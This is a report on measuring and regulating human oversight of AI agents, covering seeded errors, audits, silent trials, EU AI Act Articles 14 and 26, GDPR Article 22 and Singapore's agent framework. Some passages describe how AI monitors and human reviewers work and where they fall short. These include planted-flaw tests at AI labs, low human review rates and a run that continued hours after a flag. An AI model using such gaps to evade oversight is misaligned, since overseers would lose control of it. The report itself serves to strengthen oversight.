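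Field studies can show how often people turn approval prompts off. Yan's experiment could not, because its participants had to answer the prompts. They blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, but that figure applies only to people who keep the prompts on. Real users can switch them off, as many experienced users of Claude Code do. If 40 per cent of sessions ran without prompts or any other check, and overreach were equally common in all sessions, the same prompts would block only 36 per cent of it overall.

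### The same cancers in two settings

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast screening, comes closest to directly comparing laboratory and field. Clinicians read mammograms in an obvious experiment, where half of the cases contained cancer. They also read the same cancer cases mixed in with what seemed to be real patients, where only 1 per cent of cases contained cancer. Clinicians missed cancers in the seemingly real work that they found in the experiment. False positives fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

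The two parts differed in more than the rarity of cancer. The paper attributes the difference in results to rarity because clinicians should, if anything, try harder when they believe a patient is waiting for the result. That seems right, but for anyone applying laboratory results at work, the direction of the difference matters more than its cause. The laboratory results overstated how well the clinicians found cancer in what they believed was their ordinary work. The high recall rates of the five radiologists fit this pattern, since readers who flag more cases will find more cancers and raise more false alarms. Both studies concern X-rays, and nobody has published a comparable test with people who supervise AI agents.

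### Can an AI model play the supervisor?

Recruiting supervisors is slow and expensive, so researchers might simulate them with a language model. The closest evidence is about simulated customers, which developers already use to test service agents.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated users rated the agents more favourably than people did.

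*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers least resembled real people who spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English.

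Neither study tested simulated supervisors, who would probably be harder to get right than simulated customers. A simulated customer only needs a goal, while a realistic supervisor has to get bored, skip checks and trust the agent a little more each month. A model might approve too much because it is cooperative, or catch too many errors because it never tires. Simulated supervisors could still help a designer find a broken button before real people try the screen, but their catch rate would be a poor guide to how many errors the clerk would catch.

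### What field records leave out

Field records have a different weakness. Nobody planted the failures, so nobody has a list of them. Even a careful reviewer may judge by the wrong standard. An auditor can confirm that an invoice matches its order, for example, but a skilful forgery would match too. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that the labels in an organization's data are often proxies for what people care about, and that an outcome is visible only for the action somebody chose. Researchers had to fill that second gap in the bail study.

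Counting only known failures also makes the supervisor look more effective than she is. Of the 50 failures among 10,000 payments, the clerk stopped 40 under her original criterion. Suppose only two of the ten she missed are ever discovered. The company's records then show that she stopped 40 of 42 failures, or 95 per cent, although she actually stopped 80 per cent. Under her stricter criterion she stopped 25. If one in five of her misses is again discovered, the records show 25 out of 30, or 83 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent. The error grows as she misses more failures, because each additional miss is likely to stay hidden.

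Some fields can avoid this problem because failures eventually become apparent. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) classified 2.9 million real mammogram readings in Norway as correct or incorrect, including the negative ones. Few companies have comparable data for their agents.

Field studies also often lack a comparison group, as the Polish colonoscopy study did, so a change in the supervisors may have some other cause. People who choose a tool or a setting differ from those who don't. The companies under study usually hold the data. Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to interview developers from many firms, but confidentiality agreements and competition made people at other firms reluctant to talk. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists incomplete denominators among the typical blind spots of companies' own accounts. For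 example, a company may report 12 incidents but not how many actions its agents took.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known failure that a company inserts into a supervisor's normal workload and blocks before it can do harm. It lets researchers in the field know the correct answer, as they would in an experiment. Airports have the most established system, called threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns at once whether she caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many European airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum score and require them to pass a test before they return. At the airport studied, screeners caught 88 per cent of the projected threats.

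The catch rate for these images may differ from the rate for real weapons, because some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After correcting for how the sample was chosen, the researchers found that 34 per cent of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when it appeared in a bag. Screeners could learn to spot the images by their editing flaws rather than by recognising the threats.

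The manufacturer could adapt the method for its clerk:

1. The auditor copies past failures of several kinds, including ones the clerk missed, and changes the names and amounts.
2. Software inserts the copies into the queue at random times and ensures that they can't reach the bank, whatever the clerk does.
3. The system records whether she stops each one and how long she takes.
4. It tells her the answer as soon as she decides, or when the hour runs out, so she doesn't phone a supplier about an invoice that doesn't exist.
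5. The company reports her catch rate separately for each kind of failure.

The clerk should know that the company seeds errors and what it will do with her score, but not when the errors will appear. If she could lose her job over one bad month, she has a reason to stop everything that looks odd. The company must also test the block first, because a seeded security hole that slips into a real product can be exploited like any other.

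In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose such tests for companies whose agents do AI research. They would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. They cite a precedent in American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. Their organization, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers.

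Such a test would be difficult because people review so few transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. If planted flaws reached reviewers at the same rate as other flagged transcripts, Anthropic would need 124,000 of them flagged for reviewers to see 62. The filtering presumably favours serious cases, so the real number would be lower, but the company would still need to insert some flaws after the filter to find out how good its reviewers are.

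### How many failures are enough?

The number 62 comes from a standard formula. To estimate a catch rate near 80 per cent to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, a company needs:

failures = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

The 1.96 sets the confidence level, 0.8 and 0.2 are the expected shares of catches and misses, and 0.1 is the margin of error. Without seeding, the company has to wait for 62 real failures and find every one, including those the supervisor missed. That means independently reviewing about 6,200 actions if one in a hundred fails, or about 62,000 if one in a thousand does. The manufacturer's improved agent makes five bad payments per thousand, so about 12,400 payments would need review, just over six months' worth.

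That only narrows the clerk's catch rate to between 70 and 90 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80 and 70 per cent, a company comparing two arrangements needs about 290 failures under each, or 580,000 actions in total at one failure per thousand. The formulas also assume that the failures are independent, so the company would learn much less from 62 copies of the same forgery than from 62 different ones.

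Seeding greatly reduces the work, but it changes what the clerk sees. Her queue normally contains about ten bad payments among 2,000 a month. If the company adds 62 in one month, the rate of bad payments rises sevenfold, from 0.5 to 3.5 per cent, and people catch a larger share of them when they are more common. Spreading the 62 over six months would still roughly double the rate.

Laboratory work suggests that probe trials help people find rare targets, but mainly the targets that the probes contain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters, with extra displays mixed in that always contained one. These probes helped them find the rare letters in the ordinary displays. But when students searched for both T and O and the probes contained only one of these, they got no better at finding the other.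 In a later experiment, one letter appeared in 80 per cent of the probes, and detection of it rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. The benefit didn't depend on feedback, so it seems to come mainly from seeing the target more often.

A clerk who repeatedly sees seeded bank-account fraud may therefore get better at spotting it without getting better at spotting duplicate invoices. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. If the company seeds errors for only one month, it measures the clerk's performance while she is more watchful than she will be afterwards. If it seeds them permanently, she stays more watchful in her ordinary work, at least for the kinds of failure it seeds.

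People may also catch more because they stop payments more readily. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known targets changed how readily people reported a tumour, but the two experiments gave no convincing evidence that it improved their ability to tell tumours from healthy tissue, compared with the usual double reading. The company should therefore count false alarms as well.

### Auditing what the supervisor approved

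An independent audit examines real failures, so it avoids simulated ones that look fake. The auditor draws random samples of approved and refused actions, judges each action without seeing the supervisor's decision, and scales the results up to the whole workload. Approval logs help her decide where to look. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank's claim about how much control people have over an agent should fail if its logs show "reflexive acceptance". Quick approvals are good grounds for an audit, though they don't prove that anyone approved a bad action.

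Because failures are rare, a random sample can give a misleading estimate of how many the clerk catches. The clerk let through 9,462 of the 10,000 payments, including ten bad ones. If an auditor checked 1,000 of these, she would estimate a catch rate of 100 per cent if she found no bad payments, but about 58 per cent if she found three. She can get a more reliable estimate by checking a larger share of the riskiest payments, such as those to new accounts, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The audit also exposes suppliers' and employees' records to another reader, so she should see only what she needs.

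### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. *The silent trial* describes a trial of a model that predicted which infants had a blocked kidney. Researchers measured the probability that the model would rank an affected infant above an unaffected one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

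The manufacturer could let its agent prepare payments for a month while employees paid the invoices by hand, then compare the two. It would learn how and how often the agent fails before any money was at risk, but nothing about how its clerk would oversee the agent. In a hospital trial described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists couldn't see the AI's output. This ruled out automation bias, so the trial couldn't measure it.

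The company could show the clerk the saved payments afterwards and ask which she would have stopped. Chatrath and colleagues explain that this kind of replay is enough if a person only accepts or rejects a finished result, but that if the person's intervention changes what the agent does next, somebody has to run the agent again with that person supervising it.

Silent trials still raise ethical questions. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, American ethics boards can usually give them an expedited review, but must also decide whether the system counts as a medical device. Researchers should decide in advance what they will do if the hidden output reveals a danger that staff have missed. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found that the way researchers name and report silent trials varies widely, and that there is no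 formal guidance.

### Staged rollouts and natural experiments

A company can test whether a new arrangement changes what supervisors do by introducing it at its sites in random order. Suppose the manufacturer has 12 regional offices and a new screen that shows a supplier's old bank account beside the new one. It draws lots to decide when each office gets the screen. Each month it compares the offices that have the screen with those still waiting, using the same seeded errors or audits in both.

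Staggering the installation is fair if every office will get the screen and the company couldn't install it everywhere at once. Withholding a safeguard already shown to work would be hard to justify, so the company should decide beforehand what result would end the wait. With only twelve offices, one unusual clerk can distort the comparison. Clerks may also tell one another what they have learned from the screen. An agent update halfway through affects every office at once, so the company must compare offices in the same month rather than compare each office with its own past.

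Accidents can sometimes substitute for deliberate random assignment. The faulty scores at the child-welfare hotline and the nearly random assignment of bail cases both let researchers study real decisions under conditions that nobody had chosen for research. In such a natural experiment, researchers find a change that the supervisors didn't choose, check that the people or cases on either side of it were otherwise alike, and compare what happened. This exposes nobody to new risk, but it does involve sensitive records, and people harmed by a fault should hear about it. The main difficulty is that something else may have changed at the same time. Researchers are also limited to the natural experiments that happen to occur, which may not suit their question.

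### What a company could record

Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review like any other control that a company must validate as part of the workflow. Most of the records this requires are easy to keep, but each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Time from the request's appearance to the decision | The person may have been doing something else |
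| Refusals | Share of actions stopped | The rate falls if the agent improves or if nobody is looking |
| Edits | Share of plans or outputs changed before approval | Many edits reflect taste |
| Catch rate | Share of seeded or audited failures stopped | Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| False alarms | Share of acceptable actions stopped | Somebody has to check the refusals too |
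| Time to regain control | Time from the first wrong action to a complete stop | An average hides slow nights and weekends |
| Harm averted | Losses prevented, minus the cost of needless stops | Somebody has to estimate a loss that never happened |

The time to regain control is most useful when divided into parts. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into how long a monitor takes to raise a flag, how long a person then takes to look, and how long the problem then takes to fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor took up to 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that reported only the three minutes its staff took to respond to the flag would have left out most of the delay.

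Harm averted is the hardest measure to estimate and the closest to what the company wants to know. The clerk, using her original criterion, averts about €310,000 of losses over five months compared with leaving the agent unsupervised.

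## What does the law require of supervisors, and can compliance be tested?

A company may be able to meet its legal duties on human oversight without knowing how many failures its supervisors catch. The most detailed duties are in the European Union's AI Act, which applies them only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of this year's changes to the Act by the law firm Cuatrecasas. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not on the list, but if the manufacturer bought a second agent to screen job applicants, that one would count as high-risk. Suppose this second agent decides whom to reject, waits a day, and sends the rejection unless the recruiter who supervises it objects.

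### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the Act places no duty on the recruiter herself. It addresses the provider, the company that developed the agent, which must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, lists what the provider must enable a supervisor to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

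- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the system's output correctly.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

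Sterz and colleagues think the last two abilities reflect their conditions of causal power and self-control, and they find the Act consistent with their condition of epistemic access. But the list does not cover what the supervisor wants, so it would not rule out paying the recruiter a bonus for speed.

The second ability is an odd thing for a law to require, because a person can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) whether the law should require only awareness of the bias or regulate its risk directly. Their doubt about requiring only awareness seems justified, since urging people to be especially attentive did not improve detection in Mackworth's experiments.

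A "safe state" is also harder to define for a hiring agent than for a factory robot, which is usually safe once it stands still. Stopping the screening agent could leave hundreds of applicants without an answer. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues documented, a working group on hiring listed this as an unsolved problem. Lawyers there also asked whether the Act permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk fields at all.

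Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified it. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, because the same blurred photograph may well mislead both reviewers. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems.

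### What the employer must do

The manufacturer is the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

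"Support" could mean enough time and staff, but the article doesn't say so. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticizes the Act for having no provisions on how organizations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. A manufacturer that gave a trained recruiter 15 seconds per application would have assigned oversight to a competent person without giving her enough time to do it. Whether that breaks the law depends on how regulators and courts interpret "support."

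### Later dates and a draft standard

None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments now in force, postponed the start date for systems in the listed fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under safety law, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Certain systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but no regulator has been able to enforce it yet, so any account of what counts as compliance is still a prediction.

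Technical standards may settle much of the question. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a product that conforms to it "benefits from a presumption of conformity" with the law, as CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026) explains in connection with another AI standard. The German standards body DIN published a draft European standard on human oversight in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft's headings, listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), include reaction times, overload, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and "testing for automation bias". Testing for this bias goes beyond the awareness of it that Article 14 mentions. But DIN describes the standard as primarily for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may have less effect on how an employer arranges the recruiter's day.

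### Is the person really deciding?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, already applies to the screening agent. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. There are exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorize. A rejection sent because the recruiter didn't open the file in time probably counts as solely automated, so an on-the-loop arrangement that works well for invoices may be unlawful for job applicants.

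As the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) summarizes the regulators' position, a human reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data, so adding a token reviewer is not enough.

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to software that only produces a score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency could escape the rule by leaving the final decision to the lender, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

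The judgment suggests that the manufacturer could not avoid Article 22 just by having the recruiter click on each rejection. How often she follows the agent is the obvious evidence of whether she draws strongly on it, but that rate can mislead in both directions. A recruiter who agrees with an accurate agent 95 per cent of the time may have read every file. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often departed from the AI's advice, but a discriminatory system still changed whom they chose.

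Human involvement can also be real without improving decisions. The bail judges overrode more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, but most of them seem to have done worse than the algorithm. Article 22 protects people from being judged by a machine alone, which has some value in itself, but it doesn't ensure that the human's decision is better.

### Guidance written for agents

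Singapore's IMDA has a voluntary 2026 framework specifically for agents, which describes when an agent should stop and ask a human. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents, list the framework's four triggers for human approval. The table applies each trigger to the manufacturer's payment agent.

| Trigger | A possible rule |
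|---|---|
| High-stakes decision | Ask before any payment above €10,000 |
| Irreversible action | Ask before the first payment to a changed bank account |
| Outlier behaviour | Ask if an invoice is three times the supplier's usual amount |
| Boundary set by the user | Ask before paying a supplier with whom the company is in dispute |

Principle 10 of the Consensus states that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It therefore calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, supervisors can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help them. Approval requirements can be loosened if the agent proves reliable.

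This is more practical than approving everything, but it is hard to establish that an agent is reliable. If the payment agent makes 1,000 payments without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, or six bad payments a month, which would cost the manufacturer €48,000. This estimate also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. Before loosening the rules, the company would also need to check how well the supervisor catches failures, because she is likely to catch a smaller share of them as they become rarer.

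Attackers can also target defined checkpoints. Bengio and colleagues report that government bodies in Singapore and China treat overwhelming the human supervisor as a distinct risk. For example, a forger could send the clerk 50 unusual but harmless invoices in one afternoon and hide a forged one among them.

The European and Singaporean approaches would work well together, because Article 14 describes what a supervisor must be able to do when the agent asks, and Singapore's framework describes when the agent should ask. Under both, some limits should not depend on the agent's cooperation. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. IMDA's case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, recommends putting emergency stops on a separate control system that the agent can't tamper with.

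### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 such policies and compares the oversight they require with research on what people can do. He concludes that people cannot perform that oversight.

He also argues that oversight rules can make a faulty system acceptable without making it safer. When critics object that an algorithm makes serious mistakes, the agency that wants to use it promises that a person will check every decision. That answers the objection politically, so the agency adopts the algorithm, but the person can't catch the mistakes and they still reach the public. The rule also gives the agency and the vendor somebody else to blame.

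Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say in whether to approve it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a deployer can proceed after assigning a competent person to oversee the system.

Green's general claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms effectively is too strong. The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected some of the tool's wrong scores, though they still sent most of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation. But his proposal depends only on the claim that oversight sometimes fails and nobody can tell in advance where, which the research supports well. The practical weakness is that evidence from before adoption would come mostly from simulations, which can overstate how many failures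 people catch at work. An agency could address this by running a limited trial and keeping the system only if the field results were good enough. The proposal also suits public agencies better than companies, which have no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

### Can better institutions repair the duty?

Laux accepts that supervisors are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes redesigning the institutions around them. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he borrows from democracies, which don't assume that officials are wise or honest and so limit their terms, make them give reasons and have them decide together. For the screening agent, his principles might mean that the recruiter records why she let a doubtful rejection stand, decides the hardest cases with a second recruiter, and gives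 up the assignment after six months unless the company renews it.

This answers Green better than a promise of more training would, because the design allows for the supervisor sometimes failing. It also covers the bonus problem, which Article 14 leaves out. But Laux derives his principles from democratic theory and hasn't tested them on people who supervise AI. Fixed terms also have a drawback, because a clerk who leaves the queue after six months takes her knowledge of the suppliers with her.

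Corrêa and colleagues give a different reason to keep the duty. They argue that oversight serves fairness by making somebody answerable and bringing empathy into decisions, as well as by correcting errors. In one example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks, learns that he has been caring for his siblings and gives him more time. An automated system could grade his essays perfectly and still miss this, so a supervisor's error rate isn't the only measure of her value. But she still needs time to talk to the student and the authority to extend the deadline, so Green's question still applies to whether she can do what the rule expects.

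### Who takes the blame?

Making somebody answerable can also put the blame on a person who had little control over the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can protect the technological system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

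The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is a harder case because the safety driver was partly to blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and the company's own failures in design and supervision led to no criminal conviction. The driver may therefore have taken more than her share of the blame.

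The AI Act could also create crumple zones. It does not directly decide who pays for harm, but *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that how far a supervisor followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. The provider writes those instructions. If it tells the recruiter to "review each application carefully" and her employer gives her 15 seconds for each, both companies have documents in their favour and she has broken the rule hundreds of times a day. Fair investigators would first ask whether she could have seen the problem and stopped it, and whether anyone in her position could have kept up. Sterz and colleagues link these conditions to moral responsibility.

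### Checking documents or testing people

An inspector who wanted to know whether the recruiter's oversight complied with Article 14 could read the company's paperwork or test her. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places these at two ends of a range. With the paper's sample checklist, the inspector would check whether the supervisor has learned about her tendency to trust AI too much and had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, she would monitor the system for a set time, and the inspector would count the errors she detected and overrode correctly. The table applies both approaches to the recruiter.

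| Requirement | What the paperwork shows | What a test could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | She completed a course | Can she tell which kinds of application the agent misjudges? |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She signed a notice about it | Does wrong advice lead her into mistakes she would not make alone? |
| Override its output | Company policy gives her the authority | How many planted wrongful rejections does she stop, and how many sound ones? |
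| Stop the system | The manual describes a stop button | How long after she presses it does the last rejection go out? |

A checklist is cheap and gives every company the same questions, but an arrangement that doesn't work can still pass it. An inspector would have ticked the box for the clerk's stop button, though it could no longer stop the forged payment. A checklist also can never be complete because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum point out, one could keep adding items about the supervisor's skills or the maximum length of her shift.

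Testing comes closer to the law's purpose, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Someone must also decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. For some requirements, there is no agreed right answer to test against. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and the agent invites exactly those 80 people. It has treated equally qualified people alike but invited men at a higher rate than women. Whether the recruiter should have objected depends on whether fairness means equal treatment of equally qualified people or equal invitation rates for men and women.

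Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches, for example by testing performance when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but the worst arrangements may clearly pass the checklist and so never be tested. It would be safer to decide whom to test by how much harm a failure could do, and to test the supervisors of the most dangerous systems whatever their checklist result. Their position paper reports no trial of either method. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its choice was the best possible. Small firms without a compliance department would struggle to know what the law requires of them.

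Even a good test needs a pass mark, and Article 14 doesn't set one. The lawyers at the seminar on oversight concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine a threshold for "sufficient" oversight, because any threshold requires a value judgment. Even a clear threshold would be hard to apply with a small test. If the recruiter stopped 16 of 20 planted wrongful rejections, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, so an inspector who required 75 per cent could neither pass nor fail her with confidence.

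Real failures would take longer to collect. If the agent screened 2,000 applications a month and wrongly rejected five in every 1,000 applicants, six months of logs would contain about 60 failures, roughly enough to estimate her catch rate to within ten percentage points. Article 26 requires the company to keep the logs for at least six months, so unless other rules required it to keep them longer, it could start deleting them just as it had collected enough failures for that estimate.
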